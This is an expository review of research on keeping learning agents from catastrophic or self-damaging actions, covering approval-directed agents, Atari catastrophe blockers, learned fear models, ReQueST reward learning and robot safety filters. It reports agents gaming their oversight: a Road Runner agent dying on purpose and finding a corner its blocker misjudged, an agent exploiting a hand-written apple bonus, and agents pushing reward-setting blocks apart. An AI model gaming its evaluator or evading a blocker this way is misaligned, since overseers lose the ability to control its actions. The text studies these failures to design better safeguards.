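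Christiano also argued, in another post on Arbital, that agents like Arthur tolerate errors well. Even a very vague understanding of people is enough to predict that they won't approve of being killed. He wrote that the right interpretation of human preferences lies in a "massive crater" of good-enough ones, and that an agent with any of these will ask questions and accept corrections. Christiano reports that Yudkowsky objected that a predictor might learn that people approve of whatever maximises expected utility, get the utility slightly wrong, and predict approval for something irreversible. Christiano replied that this would be a comically bad prediction of a human. Another commenter, Ryan Carey, pointed out that an agent which searches for the highest-rated action will tend to find the evaluator's mistakes. For instance, if the evaluator badly overrates one action in 100,000 and Arthur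 considers a million, about ten of those will be badly overrated, and any of them could get the highest rating.

Hugh's approval probably drops less for self-damage than for killing the user. Hardly anyone approves of being killed, but people sometimes want a machine wiped or scrapped, or a working directory deleted. Arthur has to learn when Hugh would want this, which takes more than a vague understanding of Hugh.

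### Dewey's assessment and the replies

In 2017 the dispute affected a funding decision. Daniel Dewey led work on technical AI safety at Open Philanthropy, which was considering how much to support the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), where Yudkowsky worked. MIRI was pursuing "highly reliable agent design", an attempt to describe reasoning and decision-making in a complete and principled way, including how a system should reason about a world it is physically part of. *Embedded Agency* later gave the fullest description of this research, whose products include formal theories of embedding.

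In *My current thoughts on MIRI's "highly reliable agent design" work*, Dewey (2017) gave about a 20% chance that a mature version of this theory would significantly help people build aligned AI if they did little other alignment research. He lowered this to about 10% after considering the alternatives. He also gave a roughly 25% chance that the theory would apply to advanced AI, and a 75% chance that other research was more promising, especially training systems to reason in ways that people demonstrate or approve of.

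He had found no case in which a complete set of axioms had helped anyone predict or fix a fault in a real AI system, and AIXI was one of his main examples. He also thought learning was more likely to cope with unforeseen problems, because a formal design works only if researchers notice every critical problem in advance. A system that learns from people can pick up their rules of thumb and sanity checks, and could consult a human when a situation looks unfamiliar. He called his own arguments "pretty loose" and accepted that parts of the theory might turn out to be necessary.

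Nate Soares of MIRI replied that mistakes which look small early on can be very hard to undo. His example was the way C marks the end of a string, a choice from the early 1970s that still causes security holes. Wei Dai, another commenter, suspected that Christiano's approach looked better only because far fewer people had criticised it. Christiano answered that his approach was concrete enough to criticise, and that many of its problems would also arise in MIRI's approach.

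Supporters of theory weren't all making the same claim, which is part of the difficulty. Rice and Manheim (2022) separate four arguments in *Arguments about Highly Reliable Agent Designs as a Useful Path*. The weakest is that the theory has some value for safety. A stronger one is that people can't align advanced AI until they are less confused about agency, much as nobody could have flown to the Moon without calculus. The other two require a precise theory, which in one argument lets people build at least one safe agent from the ground up and in the other predicts how any agent will behave.

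Arthur can refuse to drop the anvil without any of this, as long as Hugh's ratings are good. The argument from confusion is stronger for damage to memory or reasoning, where Hugh may not know what to count as harm. For example, he may not know whether to approve if Arthur compresses its old memories to save space. A better theory of agents might help him decide, but so might a few trials with a backup.

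Ngo (2026), in *What just happened?*, argues that Dewey's reasoning misled the field. Dewey had counted the lack of support among AI researchers as evidence against MIRI's theory, and Ngo objects that this meant deferring to people who didn't yet take the risks of advanced AI seriously. He wants deep scientific theories because some have held far beyond the cases that inspired them, which is what Yudkowsky's critical step requires. The objection is reasonable, but it doesn't address Dewey's other main point, that nobody had used such a theory to fix a real system. Readers were divided. One doubted that intelligence is simple enough for a theory like those in physics, and another, who had contributed to MIRI's early results, saw little connection between that work and the AI systems now being developed.

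A sceptic of the methods Christiano later proposed for training such agents also defended Arthur in 2026. This writer thinks those methods won't produce very powerful AI, but that people already do something like what Arthur does. Someone who admires an honest friend won't usually trick that friend into thinking them honest, even if the trick is sure to work, because they imagine the friend's reaction to the plan while still considering it, much as Arthur predicts Hugh's. The writer doesn't explain how to build this into a machine and names two unsolved problems: the imagined overseer may drift away from the real one, and it can't judge plans that the real one wouldn't understand.

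## A classifier that blocks fatal moves in Atari games

Christiano hoped that a human could reject dangerous plans and that an agent could learn from the rejections. *Trial without Error* (Saunders, Sastry and colleagues, 2017) tested a simple form of this idea on agents learning to play Atari games. They wanted an agent to learn a game without a single catastrophe, even at the start of training. A catastrophe is an action that the human overseer considers unacceptable under any circumstances. For example, a car may drive slowly while it learns, but it must never hit a pedestrian.

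### From a human overseer to a blocker

At each step, the human overseer sees the screen and the agent's proposed move before the move reaches the game. If the move would cause a catastrophe, the overseer replaces it with a safe one, and the agent gets a penalty in place of its reward. The system stores every screen and proposed move, along with a label showing whether the overseer stepped in. The researchers then train a blocker, here an image-recognition network, to predict these labels. Once the blocker does well on examples held back from training, it takes over from the overseer and checks every move.

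Two of the researchers oversaw about the first four and a half hours of training, with the game slowed down so that they could keep up. The blocker then took over for another 12 to 24 hours at normal speed.

An Atari agent does no real harm by losing lives while it learns, so the researchers had to choose something in each game to count as a catastrophe. In Pong, a table-tennis game, the agent's paddle must not go near the bottom of the screen. In Space Invaders, the agent must not shoot the barriers that shelter it from enemy fire. In Road Runner, the agent controls a bird that must not lose a life on the first level, which mostly means keeping away from the Coyote chasing it. The overseer can prevent any of these by correcting the agent at the last moment, so the overseer had to recognise danger but didn't need to be good at the game.

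Only the deaths in Road Runner resemble self-damage. The barriers in Space Invaders protect the agent but are not part of its body, and nothing breaks when the Pong paddle enters the forbidden strip. Even in Road Runner, the harm is to a character on a screen, whose life the game can restore. The agent's policy and the computer running it are unharmed.

The blocker scores each move between 0 and 1 and stops any move that scores above a threshold. Suppose it gives a fatal move 0.2 and a harmless one 0.1. A threshold of 0.5 would let both through, 0.05 would stop both, and 0.15 would stop only the fatal one. Missing a catastrophe is much worse than stopping a harmless move, so Saunders and colleagues suggest starting with a very low threshold and raising it until the agent can learn the game.

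The blocker also needs a way to replace the moves it stops. In Pong it moved the paddle up, and in Space Invaders it kept the agent's movement but removed the shot. In Road Runner the agent had to choose again, and the blocker always allowed the move it scored as least dangerous. A blocker that must always allow one move offers little protection when the agent's character is already cornered.

### Blocking compared with penalties

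Without oversight, the agents caused more than 10,000 catastrophes in each game. With the blocker, they caused none in Pong or Space Invaders and still learned to play well. In Road Runner, deaths fell fiftyfold, from 0.005 per frame to 0.0001.

The researchers also trained agents with penalties alone. A human blocked their catastrophic moves at first, but after that no moves were blocked and each catastrophe brought a penalty. In Pong and Road Runner, the penalty was larger than all the reward an agent could collect in a game, so causing a catastrophe was never worthwhile. In Space Invaders, the penalty could not be that large because the learning algorithm capped each reward and penalty at a single point. These agents caused far fewer catastrophes than agents with no oversight, but the rate did not seem to be falling to zero in any of the games.

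An agent that learns only by trial and error can't avoid every catastrophe through penalties alone, because it has to take a bad action, or one like it, to find out that it is bad. The human's vetoes solved this problem by penalizing the agent for moves that the game never carried out. The agent should therefore have started the next phase knowing what to avoid, but it forgot. Once a neural network has learned to stay away from the bottom of the screen, its recent experience contains hardly any examples of going there, and further training can overwrite what it learned. AIXI wouldn't forget in this way, because it checks its hypotheses against its whole history.

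Saunders and colleagues tested this explanation by counting how often a trained Pong agent still attempted a catastrophe while the blocker was protecting it. It made about 12 attempts per 1,000 games. To check whether the agent's partly random choice of moves caused these attempts, the researchers made it always take its most probable move, and the attempts rose to 79. When they stopped its learning, the attempts fell to 3 with random choice and to none without it. While it was still learning, its probability of making a forbidden move varied between one in a billion and 0.3, even long after it had mastered the game.

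This is a good reason to leave the blocker on permanently. The blocker also worked on agents that hadn't supplied its training examples. In Pong, it stopped every catastrophe by several new agents, including one that the researchers had previously rewarded for entering the forbidden strip.

### The bird that earned points by dying

The Road Runner agent had an incentive to get past its blocker, because dying at the right moment made it repeat part of the first level, where points were easier for it to earn than on the second. Agents often learn to kill themselves on purpose for this reason.

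An early version of the blocker prevented the usual form of the trick, but after 16 million frames the agent found another. It ran along the top of the screen to the right-hand corner and waited there for the Coyote to kill it. The corner looked different from the rest of the game, which is presumably why the blocker failed to detect the danger, and deaths rose almost to the level of an agent with no oversight. The researchers spent 20 minutes correcting wrong labels in the 20,000 frames of training data, then retrained the blocker. The average death rate fell from 0.002 per frame to 0.0001, which would still mean 1,600 deaths in 16 million frames.

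Ryan Carey had warned that an agent searching for the highest-rated action would tend to find its evaluator's mistakes. The Road Runner agent explored at random for millions of frames rather than deliberately searching for mistakes, but training reinforced any mistake that earned points. A blocker can therefore pass every test on ordinary play and fail later, once the agent has learned to play differently.

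This incentive existed only because the game gives lives back. A robot that wrecks itself collects no reward afterwards, so it can't learn from experience that wrecking itself leads to more reward. It could learn this if its owner always repaired it and put it back somewhere with easy rewards.

Like Alexei, the Atari agents played a game in which they couldn't reach their own machinery. The Road Runner agent could look for situations that the blocker misjudged, but no move in the game could alter the blocker. The experiment tests whether learned judgements can keep an agent out of traps, but not whether they would still do so if the agent could damage its evaluator.

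### How long a human would have to watch

Saunders and colleagues estimated the cost of oversight with a simple formula:

human time = time per observation × observations per catastrophe × catastrophes needed

In Pong, the overseer took 0.8 seconds per observation, the agent attempted a catastrophe once in every 166 observations, and the blocker needed 120 labelled catastrophes. Multiplying these gives about 16,000 seconds of the overseer's time, or just under four and a half hours.

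The figure was only 166 because the agent was still playing badly. After 200,000 frames it had learned to avoid the forbidden strip, and the figure rose to about 100,000. Collecting 120 examples from an agent at that stage would have taken 110 days. So the better an agent behaves, the longer a human has to watch it to learn how it might fail.

In Space Invaders, when the overseer blocked shots at the left-hand barrier, the agent stayed to the left of it, where it had learned it wouldn't be penalised, and rarely went near the other two. The researchers estimated that labelling enough examples would take 70 hours. They avoided this by starting some games with the agent in the middle or on the right of the screen.

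The estimate was higher for Montezuma's Revenge, a game with many rooms and ledges that the agent can fall from. An agent might need 100 million frames to reach all the rooms with ledges, and a human would need at least a year to watch that many frames. Saunders and colleagues concluded that their method, as they had built it, wouldn't scale to games like this, let alone to richer environments such as Minecraft.

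They suggested several ways to save time. An agent could look for catastrophes early, so the blocker gets its examples sooner, or call for the human only when it is about to enter an unfamiliar situation. It could also learn a model of the world from safe experience and use it to infer which actions are dangerous, much as chemists avoid some chemicals that nobody has ever been exposed to. Later researchers have had people label imagined accidents, and *Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents* (2026) relies on a mentor who must know a safe action but doesn't need to recognise every catastrophic one.

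### Learning fear from past deaths

An agent's own deaths can supply the training examples if it can die repeatedly during training. In *Combating Reinforcement Learning's Sisyphean Curse with Intrinsic Fear*, Lipton, Azizzadenesheli and colleagues (2016) had already found that agents forget past catastrophes and repeat them. Lipton and colleagues gave the agent a second network, the fear model, which estimates the chance of a catastrophe within the next few moves. Each time the agent dies, the system stores the states just before the death separately. Half of the fear model's training examples always come from this store, so it continues to train on deaths even after the agent stops dying.

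Training subtracts the fear model's estimate, multiplied by a constant, from the value of entering a state, but doesn't block any moves. In a test game called Adventure Seeker, a player on a hill earns between 0 and 1 point per turn, with more points higher up, but dies by going over the top. The constant was 40, so an estimated 10% chance of falling lowered a state's value by 4 points, the most a player could earn in four turns. All the agents with a fear model stopped dying within 14 runs, while ordinary agents kept falling off occasionally.

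The warning has to come early enough for the agent to act on it. In a game where the player balances a pole on a cart, some fear models raised the alarm only five moves before the pole fell, when it was too late to save it. The researchers therefore counted the last 20 moves as dangerous. Even early warnings didn't always reduce deaths. In Seaquest, a submarine game, agents with a fear model scored more points but died about as often as agents without one.

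This method needs much less human work than watching every move, since someone only has to say afterwards which events were catastrophes. But it can only learn from catastrophes that have already happened. Fourteen runs are harmless on a simulated hill, but they don't help a robot that breaks on the first one. Lipton and colleagues make the same distinction, writing that "Atari lives lost are inconsequential, robots are expensive".

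Sanchez, Sahin and colleagues (2025), in *Avoiding Death through Fear Intrinsic Conditioning*, trained a fear detector without using the learning agent's own deaths. Its training data was 38 short sequences of another agent approaching a road and 38 of another agent moving in other directions. In their simulated world, stepping into the road ends the run without any penalty, so an ordinary learner gets no direct sign that it has died. With the detector set to a medium threshold, runs lasted an average of 135 steps out of a possible 150, compared with 115 for an ordinary agent. However, the agents with the detector hardly ever reached their goal.

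### Looking further ahead

The Atari blocker checked one move at a time, which works only if changing the last move before a catastrophe can still prevent it. *Look Before You Leap* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2021) adds a learned model of how the world responds to actions. Before each action, the system uses this model to predict up to ten steps of the agent's behaviour. If a set of blockers finds a catastrophe anywhere in the prediction, a planner replaces the action.

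One of their tests used a simulated puck that must not slide into a forbidden area. At full speed the puck needs about 12 steps to stop, so a blocker that looked only one step ahead often acted too late. The new system had almost no catastrophes in this task. With a simulated arm and a four-legged walker, it had some catastrophes, but fewer than the one-step blocker. Humans spent three to five hours labelling for each task. To get enough examples, the researchers placed the agent near the obstacle and withheld its penalties so it wouldn't learn to stay away too soon.

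In the arm task, a real arm that hit the bar could damage itself, whereas the puck would only be in the wrong place. Looking ten steps ahead is also far too little to keep the walking robot from overheating.

Similar methods now run on real robots. Li, Lei and colleagues (2026), in *Failure-Aware RL*, trained a failure predictor and a separate recovery policy for a robot arm. They used 30 to 60 minutes of human demonstrations per task, including some in which an operator deliberately steered the arm into failures. When the arm later practised by itself, the recovery policy took over whenever the predictor predicted a failure within the next few steps. Over 50 practice runs per task, this reduced failures by 73.1% on average compared with the same learning method alone. In simulation the reduction was 43.6%, and hundreds or thousands of runs per task still ended in failure.

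That is well short of the zero that Saunders and colleagues reached in two games, but the tasks are harder and use a physical arm. In most of the failures, the arm harmed an object by pushing it into a wall, hitting a decorative flower or letting a ball roll out of bounds. Li and colleagues mention that an arm can also damage itself by hitting things, but they didn't test this separately. Demonstrating self-damage would be more expensive, because an operator can repeatedly push a block that is merely treated as fragile into a wall, but few laboratories would break dozens of arms to record examples.

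People can also build a safety filter from labelled pictures of failures and a learned world model. Nakamura, Peters and Bajcsy (2025), in *Generalizing Safety Beyond Collision-Avoidance via Latent-Space Reachability Analysis*, trained a classifier to recognise failures such as spilled sweets, then used a world model to estimate when a failure would become unavoidable. Their filter overrides the robot just before that point, and it reduced failures by 63.6% compared with the robot's original policy. However, *When World Models Lie* (2026) warns that over-optimistic predictions from the world model can delay the override when the robot most needs it.

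*Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures* (Seo, Nakamura and Bajcsy, 2025) addresses the kind of mistake that let the bird die in the corner. Its filter uses several networks trained to predict what will happen next, and it also counts a situation as a failure when their predictions differ strongly. The robot therefore avoids situations that its training data didn't cover, much as Yudkowsky wanted an AI to stay close to the burritos it had seen. In a simulated task of pulling a block out of a stack, the robot failed 41% of the time without a filter, 30% with an ordinary one and 20% with this one. But the new filter overrode about 38% of the robot's actions, compared with 7% for the ordinary filter, and the share of attempts that ran out of time rose from 1% to 8%.

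## A reward model trained on imagined accidents

The people overseeing the Atari agents had to wait for an agent to attempt something dangerous, and the better it played, the longer they waited. *Learning Human Objectives by Evaluating Hypothetical Behavior* (Reddy, Dragan and colleagues, 2019) proposed generating dangerous behaviour artificially and having a person rate it before the agent starts work. The method is called ReQueST, short for "reward query synthesis via trajectory optimization".

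### How ReQueST works

ReQueST begins with a world model, a network that learns from recordings to predict what will happen, given a starting situation and a series of actions. The recordings don't need ratings, and they can come from people who already know how to stay safe.

The system uses the world model to generate short hypothetical episodes, such as a car leaving the road, and a person rates each step. An ensemble of reward models learns to predict these ratings. The system uses the ensemble to choose which episodes to generate next, and the cycle repeats until the person is satisfied.

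The agent acts in the real world only after that. It tries many plans in the world model, scores the predicted results with the learned rewards, and carries out the start of the best plan before planning again. The evaluator therefore scores results before they happen.

Most random episodes are uninformative, so ReQueST searches for better ones. It calculates how small changes to the actions in an episode would affect a measure of how informative the episode is, makes the changes that increase that measure, and repeats. *Learning human objectives by evaluating hypothetical behaviours* (Leike and Reddy, 2019) describes four such measures. Suppose a delivery robot works near a staircase and has four reward models, which give scores from -1 to 1.

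One measure is disagreement within the ensemble. If the four models score driving towards the stairs at 0.8, 0.1, -0.6 and 0.5, and all score the corridor at about 0.4, ReQueST generates an episode on the stairs, where a rating is more informative.

If all four wrongly give the stairs 0.9, looking for disagreement won't reveal the mistake. ReQueST therefore also generates episodes with the highest predicted reward, which show roughly what the agent would do if it started work now. The person sees the robot heading down the stairs and rates it -1. Ryan Carey had warned about searches that find the evaluator's mistakes, and ReQueST runs such a search on purpose while the mistakes are still harmless.

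Episodes with the lowest predicted reward supply examples of danger, which are scarce in the records of a well-behaved agent. The last measure, novelty, finds places the other searches could miss, such as a loading dock that no episode has shown and for which all four models predict a reward of 0.2.

In a car-racing game, the episodes with the lowest predicted reward showed the car driving onto the grass as fast as it could. In the episodes with the most disagreement, it drove to the edge of the road and slowed down. Leike and Reddy report that how useful each measure was depended on the task and on how much data the system had collected. The researchers also had to balance informative episodes against realistic ones, and the best balance differed between tasks.

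### A trap the agent never visited

In the simplest experiment, an agent moved around a square containing a goal and a trap. It started in the lower left corner during training and in the upper right corner, near the trap, during testing. Older methods collected ratings only on what the agent did in training. The agent soon found the goal and stopped exploring, so these methods learned nothing about the trap.

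ReQueST generated positions all over the square, including some inside the trap. Leike and Reddy report that its reward model learned the boundaries of the trap accurately, although the agent had never visited it. As the number of ratings grew, the ReQueST agent's crash rate in the test fell from about 90% to zero, while agents trained with the older methods crashed in 70% to 90% of runs. The ReQueST agent reached the goal in only 60% to 80% of runs, and in the rest it only stayed out of the trap.

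The test was easier than this makes it sound. A program that knew the right answers stood in for the human, and the world model only had to predict movement around a flat square. It didn't need to show anything breaking, because the ratings indicated which positions were deadly.

### Cliffs and blocks in three dimensions

*Safe Deep RL in 3D Environments Using Human Feedback* (Rahtz, Varma and colleagues, 2022) tested ReQueST with real people and a world model that predicted images. The agent saw a simulated arena from a first-person view and had to eat three apples, one behind a gate that opened when the agent stepped on a button. In one version the arena had no walls, so the agent could fall off the edge.

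Twenty contractors spent 160 hours recording 15,000 runs of up to 15 seconds each. The researchers asked them to explore as widely as possible without falling. Rating took only another 10 hours. For each of 700 generated clips, a contractor drew a curve showing how well the agent was doing at each moment, which gave about 25,000 ratings. Of the 700 clips, 500 showed random behaviour and 200 had the highest or lowest predicted reward. Recording and rating took far more work than the four and a half hours of oversight in Pong, but nobody had to catch a dangerous move as it happened.

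An ordinary reinforcement learning agent eventually ate all three apples, but even in the best case it fell more than 900 times before it learned not to. Training with ReQueST involved 3 to 20 times fewer falls, all of them by contractors who walked off the edge while exploring. The finished agent rarely fell and ate two apples on average. An agent that moved at random ate one and fell in about half its runs.

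The other version had walls and two red blocks, which represented a part of the agent's own machinery that its actions could affect. The distance between the blocks determined the ordinary agent's reward, which was zero at 1 metre and rose by one point for each extra metre. This agent pushed the blocks as far apart as it could instead of looking for apples. Its reward then stayed high until the end of the run, and eating an apple no longer visibly changed it. Only the ReQueST agent could do the task, although it still touched the blocks fairly often in the smallest arena.

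This is encouraging, because the ReQueST agent didn't need to know what the blocks were for. Its contractors gave the lowest rating whenever it got close to a red block, just as they did when it got close to a cliff. But unlike an ordinary agent, it couldn't alter the source of its own reward, which came from the ratings, so it had nothing to gain by moving the blocks.

The agent did exploit a rule that the researchers had written by hand. The ratings rewarded being near an apple, so the agent would have stood beside one forever. To prevent this, the researchers added a bonus of 100 whenever the predicted reward rose above 0.7 and then quickly dropped, as it should when the agent eats an apple and the apple disappears. The agent sometimes walked up to an apple, turned sharply away, and collected the bonus without eating anything.

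A large enough bonus could also outweigh the danger, even though the ratings identified it correctly. The planner looked 100 steps ahead and counted each step 1% less than the one before, so 100 steps at the lowest rating of -1 add up to only about -63. A plan that triggered the bonus almost at once and then spent its remaining steps at the lowest rating would score about 37, while standing in front of a blank wall scores zero.

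### How much of the accident must the world model show?

A world model can generate an episode in which a robot is damaged only if it represents the robot's body and how that body breaks. This seems to defeat the purpose of learning from safe recordings, since they contain no broken robots.

Rahtz and colleagues tested this by discarding every recording that contained a violation, training a new world model on the rest, and collecting new ratings of the clips it generated. The resulting agent was not significantly less safe. The contractors already knew what happens at the edge of a cliff, and their instructions were to give the lowest rating as soon as the agent got too close, so they only needed to see the edge.

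This works only if the danger is visible beforehand. Rahtz and colleagues give the example of a robot holding a porcelain cup high above a stone floor. Almost nothing separates the safe state from the broken cup, so there is no near-accident to rate. They suggest recording similar accidents with plastic cups and hoping that the world model generalises.

In *Safe Reward Learning from Human Preferences and Justifications*, Kazantzidis, Norman and colleagues want the recordings to include past failures or controlled accidents, such as a vehicle stopping gently against foam barriers. For a cliff, they would accept recordings made near the edge. In their method, a person plays inside the world model for a few minutes and crashes on purpose. This avoids ReQueST's slow computer search for informative episodes.

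The method also records why a person prefers one clip to another. For example, a preference based on safety can have a target probability of 1, and any other preference a target of 0.75. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, a target of 0.75 is met when the clips' scores differ by about 1.1, whereas training toward a target of 1 keeps widening the difference. This restores some of the information that ordinary comparisons lose, such as how much worse a collapsed bridge is than a detour. The person must still notice that a clip is unsafe.

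Poor image quality makes that harder. In clips from the 2022 world model, apples sometimes appeared and disappeared, or the whole scene turned into a jumble of colours. Contractors had to rate a clip zero if it was too blurry to follow. An accident that the world model can't render clearly would therefore count as neutral, and the agent would have no reason to avoid it.

Some damage doesn't show in an image, however sharp, and some develops too slowly for a short clip to capture. The walking robot that Ségas and colleagues tested took 19 minutes to overheat, while each clip in the 2022 study lasted less than a second. Ségas and colleagues' thermal model could predict far enough ahead, but they had to know in advance that heat was the danger.

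### What recent world models can generate

The predicted images have improved a great deal. In *Evaluating Gemini Robotics Policies in a Veo World Simulator* (2025), Choromanski, Devin and colleagues adapted Google DeepMind's video generator Veo 2 to predict what a two-armed robot's four cameras would show as it moved. They compared the predictions with more than 1,600 trials on real robots. The adapted model ranked eight versions of the robot's policy accurately but underestimated how often they succeeded.

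They also used it to look for accidents. In one generated video, the robot was told to close a laptop and did so while a pair of scissors was still lying on it. The researchers set up the same scene with real props, and the real robot did the same thing. However, the generated videos lasted only eight seconds and were unreliable at showing contact with small objects. In one, a new object appeared while the gripper was handling something else.

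A world model can produce realistic pictures and still misjudge danger. In *Evaluating Robot Policies in a World Model*, Quevedo, Liang and Yang (2025) found that evaluation with their world model tended to overestimate the value of actions unlike those in its training data. Safe recordings contain few damaging actions, so a model trained on them may overrate the actions an agent should avoid. *Robotic Video World Models* (2026), a survey, describes safety as an underexplored use of these models and their dependence on training data as a core challenge in rare or dangerous situations.

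*StressDream* (Seo, Veer et al., 2026) tested that dependence directly. A video generator of this type starts from random noise, so the same actions can lead to different videos. If a robot drops an open bag of coffee from a height, for example, the coffee spills in only some of the videos. StressDream adjusts the noise to make a second model, which can interpret video, more likely to output "yes" to a question such as whether the coffee spills. It also keeps the noise statistically ordinary so that the video stays plausible. Adjusting the noise in this way raised the share of failures detected from 54% to 94%.

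The search is like the one ReQueST uses to find low rewards, except that a person describes the accident in words. It failed when Seo and colleagues tried to produce car crashes with a driving model that hadn't been trained on collisions. The results matched the description less well than random samples from a version that had been trained on them. The search could produce rare accidents that the model had learned about, but it couldn't make up for the missing training on collisions.

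### The computer running the agent

Suppose a robot is about to tip a bucket of water over the computer that runs it. ReQueST could prevent this without any theory of how the robot's thinking depends on the computer, if the world model produced a recognisable bucket and computer and the person knew that this computer ran the robot. The person could then give the imagined scene a low rating before the water spilled.

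What happens after the water lands is harder to learn. A robot can record only while its computer works, so its own recordings never show what happens after it fails. A world model that always predicts another picture will predict one even then, as AIXI's programs do after the anvil falls. Recordings from a separate camera, or of another robot's accident, would supply some of the missing data.

The planner has the same flaw. In the 2022 study, it compared 128 plans of 100 actions each as if the agent would carry out the later actions whatever the earlier ones had done to it. A low rating for tipping the bucket can compensate for this error, provided no large reward follows later in the plan.

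For a coding agent, the world model would have to predict what commands do to files, including the agent's own. A person could easily reject a generated episode in which the agent deletes its working directory, because the danger is obvious from the command. But a slightly garbled memory file might do no visible harm until the agent makes a bad decision hours later. To show that harm, the world model would have to predict how the agent's choices change once its memory is wrong. The person could instead give a low rating to every episode in which the agent writes to the file, but the agent has to write to it to do its job.

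## Pain in people and damage avoidance in robots

Many people have believed that they think with an immaterial soul, which is much like AIXI's mistake about itself. They have still mostly protected their heads from heavy objects, so a false theory of the mind needn't make AIXI crush its computer. Cole Wyeth, who worked with Hutter on the failures of AIXI, reports that Hutter gives this as a reason why AIXI wouldn't drop the anvil.

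Critics answered that pain kept these people safe. A blow to the head hurts whatever people believe about souls, so they learn to avoid it, and AIXI has nothing similar unless somebody builds it. One critic added that people who can't feel pain do go blind from poking themselves in the eye, or die jumping off roofs to impress their friends. Another recalled that early Christians had to declare suicide a sin, because newly baptised believers could otherwise kill themselves to reach heaven sooner.

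Wyeth agrees that designers should probably give AIXI something like pain. He also thinks that a capable enough AIXI could learn to protect itself without pain if engineers kept it safe while it learned, and he has designed a variant of AIXI for this purpose.

An agent can receive a pain signal without knowing what its body is. An engineer can connect a pressure sensor in a robot's arm to the reward so that AIXI loses reward whenever something squeezes the arm, long before it has learned what an arm is.

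### People who can't feel pain

Medical records allow a rough test of the critics' claim. *Clinical features for diagnosis and management of patients with PRDM12 congenital insensitivity* describes five people who have never been able to feel pain. All five had injured themselves many times. Three had bitten off the tip of their tongue in childhood, and three had broken bones in their arms and legs.

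Children who cannot feel pain can seriously injure themselves before the age of two. At 15 months, the boy described in *Optical genome mapping identifies a homozygous deletion in the non-coding region* accidentally burned his face, neck and body with hot liquid, apparently without feeling pain. He also knocked his head and bit himself, and he fractured his skull several times. *Congenital insensitivity to pain and anhidrosis* attributes many such wounds to a "self-inflicted act of curiosity", which is similar to an agent damaging itself to see what happens.

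A failure to understand the danger probably doesn't explain all of these children's injuries. Intellectual disability is common in one form of the condition, congenital insensitivity to pain with anhidrosis (CIPA), in which people also can't sweat. But the boy with the burns had normal comprehension at 18 months. *Neglected painless wounds in a child with congenital insensitivity to pain* (Akhaddar and Malih, 2014) describes a 13-year-old with normal mental development who had injured himself since his first years. At 13 he would have known that his toes were part of his body, but he had lost a big toe and part of a finger, and his mother had brought him in with neglected wounds on his toes.

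*Multidisciplinary Approach for Dental Management of Congenital Insensitivity to Pain with Anhidrosis* gives an older estimate that nearly 20% of children with CIPA died before the age of three. We can't tell how many of them died of injuries, because these children also can't sweat and a fever can kill them. Survival has since improved with earlier diagnosis, closer supervision and better care. This suggests that supervision helps, but the same care also controls fevers.

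Supervision often starts late. Doctors recognised the condition in the five people with PRDM12 mutations only after they turned three. The three patients in *Clinical and genetic characteristics of three patients with congenital insensitivity to pain* first saw a doctor at a median age of 12 months but were diagnosed at a median age of eight years.

Even attentive parents probably can't replace everything that pain does. They can keep a toddler away from the stove, but pain also makes a child rest a broken arm. When the parents of a nine-year-old girl with CIPA took her to doctors about her ankle, she had already had a painless, deformed elbow for five years, with a fracture that had apparently never healed. With CIPA, broken bones often fail to heal even after surgeons have fixed them in place. The danger may be smaller than these reports suggest, since doctors are more likely to write about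 patients who get badly hurt. The boy with the burns had an aunt with the same condition and damaged joints, so some people evidently live with it for a long time.

On this evidence, the critics are mostly right about people. People who believed in souls had a doubtful theory of the mind, but they could feel pain and avoided most injuries. The 13-year-old presumably knew as much about his body as other boys his age, but he still lost a toe. Having an evaluator that reacts to harm seems to protect a body better than knowing that one has a body.

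Pain is an evolved way of evaluating results, so a child has to learn only what will cause it. Because small blows hurt, a child who has bumped its head on a table can guess what an anvil would do without suffering a fatal blow first. Xia wanted AIXI's trainers to create this kind of safety margin with their punishments.

Pain protects the brain less well because the brain has no pain receptors. We learn to avoid blows to the head because they hurt the scalp, but carbon monoxide can kill a sleeping person painlessly, and a drug that ruins someone's judgement may feel pleasant. People who avoid these dangers do so because someone has told them or because they understand how brains work. So Hutter's comparison gives us some reason to expect an agent to learn to avoid anvils, but little reason to expect it to learn to avoid damage that changes how it thinks.

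### Predicting a fall

Robots have sensors for tilt, joint position and motor current, but no reading is bad until someone defines it as bad. Once engineers have done so, a robot can learn to predict it. A safety critic is a learned estimate of the chance that an action will lead to a violation such as a fall, a collision or an overloaded joint. Thananjeyan, Balakrishna and colleagues (2020), in *Recovery RL*, train one with this rule:

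risk now = c + (1 - c) × γ × expected risk at the next step

Here c is 1 if the robot is already in violation and 0 if it isn't, and γ is a number slightly below 1 that makes distant violations count for less. If γ is 0.9, an action that will certainly cause a fall three steps later has a risk of 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9, or about 0.73. The risk is 0.31 if the fall is 11 steps away and 0.28 if it is 12 steps away, so a threshold of 0.3 gives the robot at most 11 steps of warning. An action with a 40% chance of causing a fall three steps later has a risk of 0.29, so the robot would take it.

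The critic learns from what happened after each action, so nobody has to judge the action itself, as they would to train a blocker on human decisions. When the critic's estimate of the risk is too high, a recovery policy takes over from the task policy. Thananjeyan and colleagues trained the recovery policy to choose actions that lower this estimate. They trained the task policy as if its own proposed action had produced the recovery action's result. Without this change, the task policy rarely succeeded, because it couldn't learn what followed from its proposals.

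The critic still needs examples of violations. The researchers supplied them before the main training by placing the agent in various positions and steering it into the nearest obstacle. They then tested the method on a da Vinci surgical robot, which has delicate and expensive arms. Using only an overhead camera, the robot had to bring the tip of an arm within 2 mm of a target without touching 3D-printed obstacles. The method's ratio of successes to violations was about three times that of the next best method, although each method had only three runs. In most of the simulated and physical tasks, the recovery policy was already in control when a violation occurred, which means the critic had usually predicted the danger but the recovery policy had failed to avoid it.

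A learned critic can also be too cautious. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning for Legged Locomotion*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2022) replaced the critic with hand-written limits on a real four-legged robot, a Unitree A1. A recovery controller took over if the body dropped below 20 cm or rose above 30 cm, tilted more than about 15 degrees, or moved sideways or rolled too fast. The robot learned an energy-saving gait in 45 minutes and a narrow "catwalk" in 29 minutes without falling. It fell fewer than five times in 28 minutes of practice at balancing on two legs.

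Early in the catwalk training, the recovery controller ran for 6.8% of the steps, and the robot didn't fall. With a learned critic of the earlier kind, the robot also didn't fall, but the recovery controller ran for 75.6% of the steps, which left little time for learning to walk. Yang and colleagues attribute this to the critic's training in simulation, which used the behavior of a policy meant to cause violations. They also found that a recovery controller tuned in simulation worked better on the real robot than a learned neural network.

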